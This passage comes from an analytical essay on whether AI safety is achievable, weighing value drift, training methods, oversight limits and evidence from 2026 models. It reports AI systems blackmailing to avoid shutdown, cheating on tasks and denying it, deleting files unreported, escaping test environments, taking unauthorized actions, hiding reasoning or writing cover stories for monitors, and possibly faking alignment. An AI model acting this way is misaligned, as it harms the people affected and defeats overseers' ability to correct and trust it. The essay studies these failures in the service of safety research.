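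Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years. Life needed billions of years to produce a species that could cause a mass extinction, but Ellen expects machines to evolve much faster, because they can reuse existing software, copy code accurately and replace hardware within days or months.

Ellen draws two conclusions. The weaker one is that nobody can soundly guarantee that the risk of human extinction will stay below any reasonable limit. Like the undecidability results, this leaves open whether a disaster will happen. The stronger one is that the probability of extinction approaches certainty over time, and only this would show that safe values are bound to fail.

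### Can control keep up with selection?

In the comments on Ellen's post, one commenter accepts that the physical needs of machines would create a real pressure, but sees no reason it must overcome every other pressure. The commenter calls that outcome plausible but not logically necessary, and says the argument shows at best that safety is unsolvable in practice. Ellen replies that unsolvability in practice would also be reason enough to restrict AI development. That may be true, but relying on it means giving up the claim to have shown that safety is impossible in principle.

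The commenter also points out that machines could use the rest of the solar system. Ellen answers that this is like expecting an invasive species in Australia to move to another island. Ellen argues that a population of machine parts can't decide anything together, and that those that stayed on Earth, where resources are easier to reach, would multiply faster than those that left. Even a few decades with some machines still here could end civilization. But this reply assumes that nothing polices the machines that stay. People also don't need every machine to leave, as long as the ones on Earth keep it habitable.

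As the next example of a civilization holding back in this way, the commenter points to India, where most Hindus have not eaten cows for many generations, although eating them would be profitable. Ellen objects that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old and that cows need almost the same environment as humans, while machines do not. The point about age makes more sense in generations than in years, since the estimate for machines is only 500 years. At 25 years each, 4,000 years is 160 human generations, while machines that replaced their hardware every month would go through 6,000 hardware generations in 500 years. Ellen also says that restraint among machines would have to be virtually universal, because a small group that ignored it could keep growing.

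The dispute is over the third and fourth steps. Ellen describes a "fundamental inequality" between control, which acts on the few effects that an AI can track, and evolution, which acts on all of them. The commenter asks why the problem would be intractable for every possible mind, however good its control theory. Ellen reports that another reader found the claim that evolution would win more asserted than proved.

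That reader has a point. A thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady without tracking what heats or cools the room, because it measures the temperature and corrects it. An AI that wanted to keep people alive could monitor the air, water, food and climate without tracing everything that affects them. Ellen anticipates this argument and says temperature and pressure are misleading examples because they are easy to measure and control. In Ellen's view, the machinery would also need innumerable other conditions, and selection would favor these in ways its built-in methods could not detect or correct. Some harms do stay hidden for a long time. Industry used CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, for over 40 years before chemists recognized the danger in 1974. Governments agreed to phase them out in 1987, before the damage was catastrophic. Ellen prefers the example of climate change, which people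 understand well and have not stopped. Neither example shows how well a much more capable and better coordinated civilization would handle such harms.

Selection also needs variation that parts pass on. A worn chip does not pass on its defects if the factory builds its replacement from a checked master design. Even if machines copy themselves with changes, inspection can still stop harmful changes from spreading. Suppose one machine in a million has a harmful change that lets it multiply 1 percent faster than the others. Without inspection, its descendants would make up half the population after about 1,400 generations. If inspectors removed a tenth of them in each generation, their share would shrink by about 9 percent per generation. Ellen's best answer is that selection favors changes that the inspectors miss, just as it favors viruses that escape the immune system. Ellen also thinks that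 safeguards imposed by people would make the machinery less fit, so versions without them would take over. Both answers assume that variants are already multiplying outside anyone's control.

The author of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, takes no side on whether the argument is true, but reports having become less sceptical of it. In the comments, a reader objects that creating and maintaining protections takes intelligence, so control should be easier for a superintelligence than for people. The reply is that this disputes only how large the control problems are, not whether they exist. But their size is what matters, because an AI can survive any number of small failures if it repairs them faster than they accumulate.

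### Copying errors and majority votes

The commenter in the exchange with Ellen suggests that a superintelligence could protect its values with many redundant safeguards, all of which would have to fail at once. If these safeguards left a 0.1 percent chance of an uncorrected change in values each time the AI replaced itself, the original values would have a 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent, chance of surviving 1,000 replacements.

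Now suppose the AI keeps three copies of its values. After each generation it compares them and, if one differs, overwrites it with the version the other two share. The original values disappear only if at least two copies change in the same generation. If p is the chance that any one copy changes, this happens with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, which is about three in a million when p is 0.001. The chance of surviving 1,000 generations rises to about 99.7 percent.

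The regular repairs are essential. If the three copies changed separately for 1,000 generations and voted only at the end, the original values would have only about a 31 percent chance of keeping a majority, which is worse than keeping a single copy. Even with regular repairs, no fixed number of copies preserves the values forever, but a few extra copies can preserve them for much longer. The values have about a 5 percent chance of surviving a million generations with three copies, and about a 99 percent chance with five.

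These figures assume that errors are independent. If one change in ten instead affected every copy at once, the chance of surviving 1,000 generations with three copies would fall to about 90 percent. Adding more copies would hardly help, because a vote can't correct an error that all the copies share. If every change affected all the copies, the chance would fall back to 37 percent.

Random faults, such as a damaged memory chip, are mostly independent if the copies are in different places, but other errors are not. Copies that learn from the same data may all draw the same mistaken conclusion, and a faulty update or an attacker could change all of them together. Selection also pushes every copy in the same direction. Ellen replies that redundancy works for aircraft software because engineers know what has to stay safe and conditions are fairly stable, whereas learning machinery keeps acquiring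 functions that its original safeguards did not cover.

Comparing copies also can't reveal a change in how the AI interprets its values. A law's wording can stay the same for centuries while judges come to read it differently. *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026) quotes a related warning from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He regards generalization as the fundamental challenge of alignment, because smarter machines work with higher-level concepts and in surroundings increasingly unlike their training, where they may fail to apply the values they learned. This could happen even if an AI kept a perfect record of its values.

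### A ruler that falls apart

*God Hates Singletons*, a December 2023 essay by Wolf Tivy in Palladium, also centers on changing concepts. A singleton is Bostrom's term for a single agent that dominates the world. Many writers on alignment have expected a self-improving AI to become one and then hold its values fixed forever. Tivy thinks this is impossible. To stay a singleton, the AI would have to keep its original goals and remain one agent, and he doubts it could do either. Remaining one agent would mean, for example, that its data centers on the east and west coasts of the United States never went to war with each other.

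Part of the case is that acting successfully on values undermines the concepts they depend on. Tivy argues that Americans in the 18th century had a fairly clear idea of liberty, but the society they built with it has made the idea ambiguous. An AI that transformed the world would make its own concepts far more ambiguous. For example, if it had to protect people, it might meet minds that were partly human, or copies of human minds, and its old concept of a person would not settle what to do. People deal with such problems by letting their values change, but an AI guardian with fixed values must not do that.

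Tivy also expects a ruler to split into factions. A mind that governs a world needs specialized parts, much as a state needs an army, intelligence agencies and a treasury. Even parts that share the same ultimate values compete for resources, and they have less reason to cooperate once the ruler has no outside enemies. Any war between them would destroy the values that did not help to win it.

The last part of the case is mathematical. MIRI spent years looking for agent designs that would provably keep their values and cooperate with copies of themselves. Tivy says these efforts failed because of theorems about self-reference, including the halting problem and Löb's theorem. By Löb's theorem, if a consistent formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", it can already prove the statement. Such a system therefore can't certify all its own proofs, because it could then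 prove every statement, including false ones. This makes it difficult for an AI to approve a successor on the grounds that everything the successor proves will be true.

But the same theorem makes some cooperation possible. Two programs that can read each other's code will cooperate if each is written to cooperate when it can prove that the other will, provided they search long enough for a proof. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, and by Löb's theorem this implies that such a proof exists. The theorems limit what a system can prove about itself in general, but they don't show that every powerful agent must lose its values or break apart. MIRI's failure to find a complete design also doesn't show that none exists.

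Tivy's historical evidence is about minds and states, none of which could copy themselves exactly or inspect their own workings. It gives good reason to doubt that values would last forever, but little indication of how soon they would fail. Tivy nevertheless concludes that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction, and that the orthogonality thesis is false because only values that serve survival are stable. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because Bostrom's thesis is about which goals an intelligent agent could have, and an agent can have a goal that it will later lose. Palladium's essay also recommends slowing AI down and making it more careful and open to correction, which would be worthwhile if drift took centuries.

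If no ruler is stable, the alternative is many AIs. The technologist Ramez Naam defends this alternative in an interview, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026). His interviewers call a singleton an "uncorrectable monopoly", and Naam hopes that people will use each other's AIs to check each other's AIs. He would change his mind if he believed that one model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction. In terms of the calculation above, AIs from different makers are more likely to make independent errors than copies of one AI. But they also compete, which allows selection among them. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, looks for ways good values might be at an inherent disadvantage against "locust-like" ones. For example, an AI that spends resources on keeping people alive has less left for growth than one that doesn't. A diverse group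 of AIs could therefore protect good values against accidents and still lose them to competition, unless its members enforced limits on growth.

### An AI's own alignment problem

Any AI that builds a more capable successor also faces the risk that the successor won't share its goals. One commenter on Ellen's post would leave this problem to the first aligned AI, which should be better at solving it than people are. Ellen objects that nobody has shown the AI's error correction would be good enough. Another reader asks whether an aligned superintelligence that accepted Landry's argument would shut itself down.

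The difficulty of alignment might even slow AI progress by itself. If alignment is hard for AIs too, a cautious AI might refuse to build a successor until it could do so safely, whether or not its own goals were good for people. In *Alignment might be hard for us and easy for them*, frmsaul (2026) finds this argument attractive but disagrees with it, because machine values may be "wider" than human ones, just as robots can work in a wider range of temperatures than people can. People would reject a future that had almost everything they care about but lacked one thing, such as a world of apparently happy beings with no inner experience. An AI with wider values might accept a successor that was only roughly like itself.

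It is easy to imagine an AI passing some goals on to a successor. An AI that wanted only decimals of pi could test a successor by checking the digits it produced, and would not care about the rest of the successor's character. But nobody knows whether a real superintelligence would have such simple goals. An AI that learned its values from human writing might have goals as complicated as ours and as hard to pass on.

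The range of AI values that would be safe for humans may also be wider than frmsaul suggests. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If so, neither an AI nor its successors would have to share every human value to be safe. People would need to preserve the AIs' willingness to follow instructions and accept correction, which is much less than a complete picture of a good future.

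If frmsaul is right, though, the difference favors misaligned AIs. An AI that cared about people and knew how hard human values were to pass on would have good reason to stop and wait, but a misaligned AI with simple goals could go ahead, and its descendants would probably keep those goals.

There is a little evidence about how current models revise their own principles. In *What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?*, Naam (2026) let AI models edit the documents that define their guiding principles. Every model he tested added rules to make itself more honest and to protect people more diligently, and put the wellbeing of users and society above the interests of the company that made it. This is encouraging because it shows that self-revision need not start by discarding human interests. But the models had learned from human writing what good rules look like, and a model can write better rules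 without becoming more likely to follow them.

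## Whether training can give an AI safe values

Protecting an AI's values from drift makes sense only if the values are safe to begin with. Developers who want to give an AI safe values face three practical obstacles. People can't fully write down what they want. Training shapes what an AI does, but not necessarily why. And people can't reliably judge work far beyond their own ability. This third obstacle is especially dangerous if the first serious failure leaves nobody to correct it.

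### Wishes that nobody can write down

Stuart Russell calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model". A person sets a goal, such as winning a game of chess or getting to the airport, and the machine works out how to achieve it. In an October 2026 interview with The Information, reported in InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell said the standard model worked well in laboratories because machines there could do so little. If a robot can only roll around a lab, the person who sends it to the elevator can foresee most of what might happen. A powerful AI in the outside world has far more ways to reach a goal, and many of them would horrify the person who set it. Russell's example is King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and whose food, drink and family turned to gold as a result.

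Russell argues in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) that more careful wording would not be enough, because nobody can list every goal, exception and caveat and give each the right weight, or even know what the right ones are. A machine that pursued an incomplete list would also try to stop people from switching it off.

In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Russell proposes building machines whose only aim is to give people what they want. The machines are uncertain what that is and have to learn it from people. Researchers call the resulting interaction an assistance game.

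Suppose an AI gardener is considering whether to cut down an old tree that shades a house. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the family would welcome the light, which would be worth 10 points to them, and a 40 percent chance that they love the tree, in which case losing it would cost them 10 points. It has three options:

- Cutting the tree down without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average.
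- Leaving the tree alone is worth 0 points.
- Proposing to cut it down and accepting the family's answer is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points, provided that the family knows what it wants.

The AI therefore asks, and it also has a reason to let the family switch it off. If somebody runs out of the house and reaches for the switch as the saw starts, that is evidence that they love the tree. An AI whose goal is to do what the family wants then has no reason to resist. An AI with the fixed goal of letting in more light would treat the switch only as an obstacle.

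An AI could learn about human wishes from many sources besides direct answers. In the interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell points out that books contain a great deal of information about what people want, and that people constantly infer the purpose of each other's behavior. For example, someone acting strangely at a cash machine might seem to be trying to get around the withdrawal limit, until an observer notices a person filming and realizes that the scene is part of a movie.

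The cash machine also shows a weakness of the approach, since one missing fact can lead an observer to the wrong conclusion. Such mistakes matter more as the AI becomes more confident. If the gardener is 99 percent sure that the family wants the light, cutting without asking is worth 9.8 points and asking is worth 9.9, so even a short delay could make asking the worse choice. The family may also answer wrongly. When the gardener was 60 percent sure, asking was better than cutting as long as the family was wrong less than 40 percent of the time. At 99 percent, they must be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. A superintelligence that had studied people thoroughly might conclude that it knew their wishes better than they did, and ignore their objections.

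That would do little harm if the AI were right, but it can be confident and wrong if the true answer is not among the possibilities it considers. If the gardener considers only light and beauty, it could dismiss the family's protests as sentimentality, when they actually want to keep the tree because its roots hold up the slope behind the house. The result in Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey applies here too, because an AI cannot separate people's wishes from their mistakes by observation alone. An AI might also find it easier to change people's wishes than to satisfy them, for instance by persuading the family that bare gardens are beautiful. To prevent this, its designers would have to specify which kinds of persuasion are acceptable, which would bring back part of the original problem.

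A more familiar objection is that people want different things. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell replies that this is "far from impossible to handle", and gives the example of a simple AI that maximizes the total benefit to everyone. If cutting down a tree would give two family members 10 points of benefit each from the extra light, but a third would lose 25 points because they value the tree, the AI would leave it standing. Comparing benefits between people is controversial, but Russell observes that machines could settle most moral dilemmas the wrong way without catastrophe, and that human survival isn't a moral dilemma. This is a good answer to the claim that moral disagreement makes safe AI impossible, though it is less helpful to a minority whose wishes the AI repeatedly overrides.

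Russell told The Information that perfect alignment is unattainable. He first used the term in 2014 and now regrets it, because people think the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want. He also thinks developers cannot align a system once and then leave it to run. He does not seem to accept the first step of the pessimist's argument, though the headlines make it sound as if he does. He wants governments to certify AI models before sale, as they certify airliners, which would be pointless if no model could ever be safe enough. Assistance games are also meant for an AI that does not know exactly what people want.

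The larger difficulty is building such a machine. An assistance game describes the goal an AI should have, but developers don't program goals into today's most capable AIs. They train a neural network and then find out how it behaves.

### Rewarding behavior without knowing the motive

Language models have learned a lot about human wishes from their training text, so when they act against those wishes, ignorance is often not the cause. In a well-known test, a model handles email in a fictional organization that is about to shut it down. The emails show that the employee in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes threatened to reveal the affair unless the employee cancelled the shutdown. In their explanations, they often acknowledged that this could be blackmail, then gave priority to the goal they had been assigned.

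Developers first train a model to predict text. They then show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely. Each step adjusts the model based on its output, so a model that refuses to commit blackmail because it is wrong earns the same reward as one that refuses because it suspects a test. The two may act very differently when nobody is watching.

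Anthropic tries to shape the motives of its Claude models by teaching them the reasons for good behavior. The main text it uses is a constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of teaching these reasons to older models. They first investigated why Claude had resorted to blackmail in a test, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in its safety training. That training consisted almost entirely of conversations, so the model had little guidance for situations where it could act on its own by using tools such as email. It seems to have treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories do. In one version of the test, it behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

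The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The average results across the three tests were as follows:

| Added training data | Amount (tokens) | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar dilemmas | about 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
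| A larger set of such refusals | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in nearly identical situations made surprisingly little difference. Examples that included good reasons worked much better. The most efficient examples were conversations in which Claude advised a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight. They achieved the same result as the largest set of refusals with about one twenty-eighth of the data, even though Claude itself faced no dilemma and used no tools in them.

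The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the rate of harmful choices rose to 19 percent.

This result is important because the advice differed from the test. A model can learn to refuse blackmail in emails by memorizing what such tests look like, but memorization would not explain why advising other people changed its own conduct. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated check for misbehavior. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test can make a model look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training.

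In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on invented documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories were not about blackmail and many described ordinary, difficult conversations. In smaller models, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training was also meant to make the models harmless. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

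After the advice training, the model's explanations also sounded better. In one example, it considered five possible responses to its shutdown, rejected blackmail as a betrayal of its principles, and concluded that an AI willing to blackmail its operators ought to be shut down. The explanations are weaker evidence of good motives than the change in behavior, since a model can also learn to write admirable ones. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, which is some reason for caution. The gap was still there in Opus 4.5.

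*Teaching Claude why* reports that Opus 4 blackmailed people in up to 96 percent of runs of this test, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so. Anthropic has applied the new methods to every production model since Opus 4.5, but they have not prevented other kinds of misconduct. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, and Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The testers had removed the models' safeguards against hacking, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to the models, which engaged in motivated reasoning and were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also lists case studies from July in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified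 labels meant for monitoring AI.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. His assessment is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious training generalized badly. They showed that some methods carry over to one set of very different situations, but Lindsey's assessment suggests that developers can't yet count on this. Together, the two sources are evidence that training can affect behavior beyond the cases it covers, but also evidence against relying on it to do so in a superintelligence.

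### Work that people cannot judge

In all these experiments, someone could recognize the bad behavior, such as a threat to expose an affair. Suppose an AI designs a new kind of computer chip with a flaw that no human engineer would notice. Training would reward the design, and the AI would learn that such flaws go unpunished.

In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike says the hard problem of alignment is aligning models whose actions people can no longer follow. Researchers currently read what their models write when they create training data, investigate failures and measure progress. If they couldn't, he says, they would be trying to raise the score on a test that they can't look at and don't fully trust. One possible remedy is scalable oversight, in which AIs help people judge work that is too difficult for people to judge alone. For example, one AI might search another's chip design for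 flaws and explain them to an engineer. Leike's team spent much of 2025 on difficult tasks without clear right answers and made little progress. Their best guess is that reasoning didn't help with the tasks they had labels for, which would make those tasks poor for testing.

MIRI thinks developers will run into this problem before they are ready. Bensinger and colleagues argue that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, that these are very likely to be the wrong ones, and that building it would then be lethally dangerous. They also expect AI to pass the human level quickly. In the board game Go, programs went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after training for three days without any human games. Transistors switch at least ten million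 times faster than neurons fire, and developers can enlarge an AI by adding chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limits the size of human brains.

If general AI moved through the human range as fast as Go programs did, developers would have little time to study systems only slightly more capable than themselves. But Go is unusually well suited to fast progress, because a program can play millions of games against itself and each game has a clear winner. Progress in running a company or a government would be slower, since the results take longer and are harder to judge. MIRI's case is strongest for skills where an AI can check its own work, such as mathematics and programming, but these include much of what an AI would need to improve itself.

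A less pessimistic version of the argument comes from inside Anthropic. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) starts from the view that most current language models are pretty well aligned. Hubinger, who works on alignment at the company, then uses a graph by his colleague Chris Olah to ask how hard the rest of the problem might be. The graph compares different views about the difficulty of AI safety, on a scale that includes these levels:

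- **Trivial.** Ordinary development is enough.
- **Steam engine.** Engineers can succeed by building something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it.
- **Apollo.** Success takes an effort like the one that put people on the Moon.
- **P vs. NP.** The problem is as hard as one of the deepest questions in computer science.

Hubinger thinks that if developers only have to remove bad behavior they can easily detect, alignment is at one of the two easiest levels of difficulty and they will probably succeed. He considers the Apollo level quite possible. He is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P vs. NP, but thinks it could come close. He argues that researchers have not yet encountered the problems that would make alignment hard, so their success so far does not rule out the harder levels.

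Hubinger distinguishes three ways an AI could acquire bad motives. The first is that learning to predict text might be enough to give an AI its own goals. He once put the chance of this being a catastrophic problem at 5 to 10 percent, then lowered it to 1 to 5 percent after much larger models showed no sign of it.

The second, to which he had given 10 to 15 percent, is that further training might bring out a bad character among the many that a model can imitate. A character that resorts to blackmail is one example. So far such characters have been easy to catch, but Hubinger expects this to get harder. A weak model imitates a superintelligence badly, so training favors simpler characters, such as the crude villains of science fiction. A stronger model can imitate a superintelligence well, and training might then favor that character because it gets better results. If that character were misaligned,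 it could be much better at hiding its misalignment.

He worried most about the third, which he put at 20 to 25 percent. Companies have good commercial reasons to train AIs on long projects in the real world, such as running a business. Training of this kind rewards gathering resources and influence, and enough of it could turn a model into an agent with lasting goals. Such an agent would have reason to behave well during training so that nobody changed its goals. Training would then stop correcting those goals, because rewards depend on results and the results would look fine. Hubinger wrote in November 2025 that there had been too little training of this kind to test the idea, but that companies were clearly moving towards it.

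These percentages are one researcher's judgments, and nobody has a way to calculate them. The mechanism is more informative because it implies that problems should be rare and obvious at first, then become harder to see as models improve. There is already one early sign of this. Hubinger was reassured that people could still understand what models were doing by reading their work. A year later, Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Interpretability, which examines a model's internal activity, might compensate. Hubinger sees no fundamental reason why interpretability must get harder with scale, since a more capable model can act better in a test but may be no better at avoiding thoughts about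 the test.

Developers also hope to have AI do much of the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, built automated researchers with Claude Opus 4.8 and gave each one a known failure to fix, such as deception or flattery. The AI read the literature, proposed a training method, trained another model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and used safety tests to look for improvements. The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures the team studied. They also worked on a test the AI had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse, and giving the AI human ideas to start from didn't help it.

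This weakens the claim that there won't be enough time to solve alignment, at least where researchers can measure success. But Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks because an automated researcher can be dangerous when its mistakes might fool a human judge. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that such tests only approximate real misconduct, and that the team did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. There is no equivalent of the computer check of the Riemann proof for a proposal to align a superintelligence. Hubinger supports automating the research but notes that people would first have to align the automated researcher.

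### The record in 2026

Both sides can find evidence in the most capable models of 2026. In September, OpenAI canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's account that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but worse in two other respects. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within the limits of a task and persisting when it becomes difficult.

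This is an ordinary engineering failure, and the developer caught it in time. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about seven weeks later and did very well in independent tests by the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures, among other things, how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

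Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, the lowest rate among 20 models. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, the highest rate. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7. Some of the most capable models cheat least, so making AI more capable does not inevitably make it cheat often. Still, at a rate of 0.8 percent, a company that gave its agents a million such tasks a day would have about 8,000 cases of cheating each day.

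The low rates also come from a favorable selection of models, because the tracker covers only released models and GPT-6.1 Astra was never released. Only five months earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute had tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. In the same month as those tests, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a test.

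Cawley (2026) quotes the view that a model's cheating on low-stakes tasks is a warning about settings with higher stakes. Some experimental evidence supports this. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August that models which had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. But a model that does small tasks honestly might still cheat when it has much more to gain.

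The companies' unreleased models are the closest to superintelligence, and outsiders know least about them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, says that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. In internal tests, these models have been difficult or impossible to contain. Some have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want to stop training new models.

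The sources are anonymous and Axios published no test results, so it is hard to tell how serious the failures were. But the failures are the kind Hubinger predicted, and neither company denied them in its reply. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe and the hardest safety work is still ahead. Axios also says the internal models have not yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. If their developers already struggle to control them, a superintelligence would presumably be harder to control with the same methods.

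### Generalizing without a safe test

Carlsmith says in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) that disaster requires AIs to be both able and motivated to take power from humanity. Every test so far has examined the motives of AIs that lacked this ability. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the essay behind the talk, he calls a situation in which an AI could successfully go rogue a "dangerous input" and any other situation a safe input. Developers can't test how an AI behaves on dangerous inputs, because they might not recover from a failure. They have to get the behavior right the first time, which he calls "generalization without room for mistakes".

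Random testing cannot close this gap, because no test gives the AI a real chance to take over. Developers can stage a fake opportunity, as the blackmail tests do on a small scale, but this works only if the AI believes the opportunity is real. Hubinger sees signs that models are getting better at recognizing tests.

Carlsmith suggests dividing the problem into four steps:

1. Make sure that the AI follows instructions on safe inputs, and that people can accurately tell whether it does.
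2. Make sure that it isn't faking this good behavior in order to mislead them.
3. Study how its behavior carries over from one kind of safe input to another, until there are good grounds for confidence that it will also follow instructions on dangerous ones.
4. Give it instructions that rule out going rogue.

The second step makes the third much easier. An honest AI might still fail in a new situation, but it would not try to hide its weaknesses from the people testing it. They could then study smaller changes in its situation. For example, they might train an AI only on tasks where it handles small sums of money, then check whether it stays honest when it controls a large budget that they can still recover. If they could repeatedly predict such results, they would have some reason to trust a prediction about a situation they could not test.

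This answers the claim that a safe test is necessary for any progress, but it doesn't show that the method will work. Carlsmith says that the first three steps each involve deep challenges, and he hesitates even to call the proposal a plan. He thinks that attempts to prevent faking could easily fail. Even the first step requires people to judge work beyond their ability. He hopes that AI will speed up the research. Three months after the essay, he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he would help design Claude's character and constitution.

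Some experiments on current models bear on Carlsmith's second and third steps. *Teaching Claude Why* is early work on the third step, since it found training that carries over to safe inputs very different from the training examples. The findings about hidden reasoning suggest that the second step will be difficult. A method that fails on current models is unlikely to be enough for a superintelligence, so experiments can rule methods out. Success on current models is weaker evidence, because a superintelligence would have options that they lack and might recognize tests that fool them.

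The same limit applies to MIRI's prediction, because cheating and blackmail show that present methods are unreliable but not that every later method will fail. The people who see the best evidence have not settled on either extreme. Transformer reports that the researcher Dalrymple finds current models more aligned than he expected but still puts the existential risk from AI at 5 percent or more. Kutasov and colleagues, whose results are among the most encouraging, write that aligning superintelligent AI remains unsolved and that they can't rule out situations in which even Claude Opus 4.5 would choose to take catastrophic action.

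## Whether an AI would need human labour and trade

If training fails to give a superintelligence safe values, people might still survive because their work helps it reach its goals. The last step of the pessimist's argument depends on whether this is true. People could be useful because machines can't yet do certain jobs, or because the AI gains more by leaving some jobs to people, even jobs that machines do better, and spending its own time on something else.

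### How long machines will depend on people

Every AI now depends on people, who run the power stations and chip factories, deliver the fuel and replace broken parts. An AI that killed everyone tomorrow would soon lose its electricity, and with it any chance of achieving its goals. A misaligned AI that understood this would have a strong reason to keep people alive and working.

That reason lasts only until machines can do the physical work, and robots are improving quickly. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's Carolina Parada announced the company's newest model for controlling robots in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The company tested it with Mercedes-Benz on car production lines in Hungary and Germany. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot picked up loose metal brackets and sorted them into the right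 containers 96 percent of the time.

This was a proof of concept for a single task. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), notes that the company did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long they took or how fast the line ran. A failure rate of 4 percent is also high for a factory. If a job had 20 such steps and nobody corrected mistakes, the robot would complete it without an error only about 44 percent of the time. The model was less reliable on other tasks. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), it closed the lid of a toolbox in 93 percent of attempts, took down a hanging cup in 75 percent and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52 percent. The earlier model had never succeeded at the toolbox or dustpan task.

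General-purpose language models can control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test with a simulated humanoid that had 29 joints and two three-fingered hands. Each language model practiced a task five times, keeping only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. It succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But all the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none of them finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

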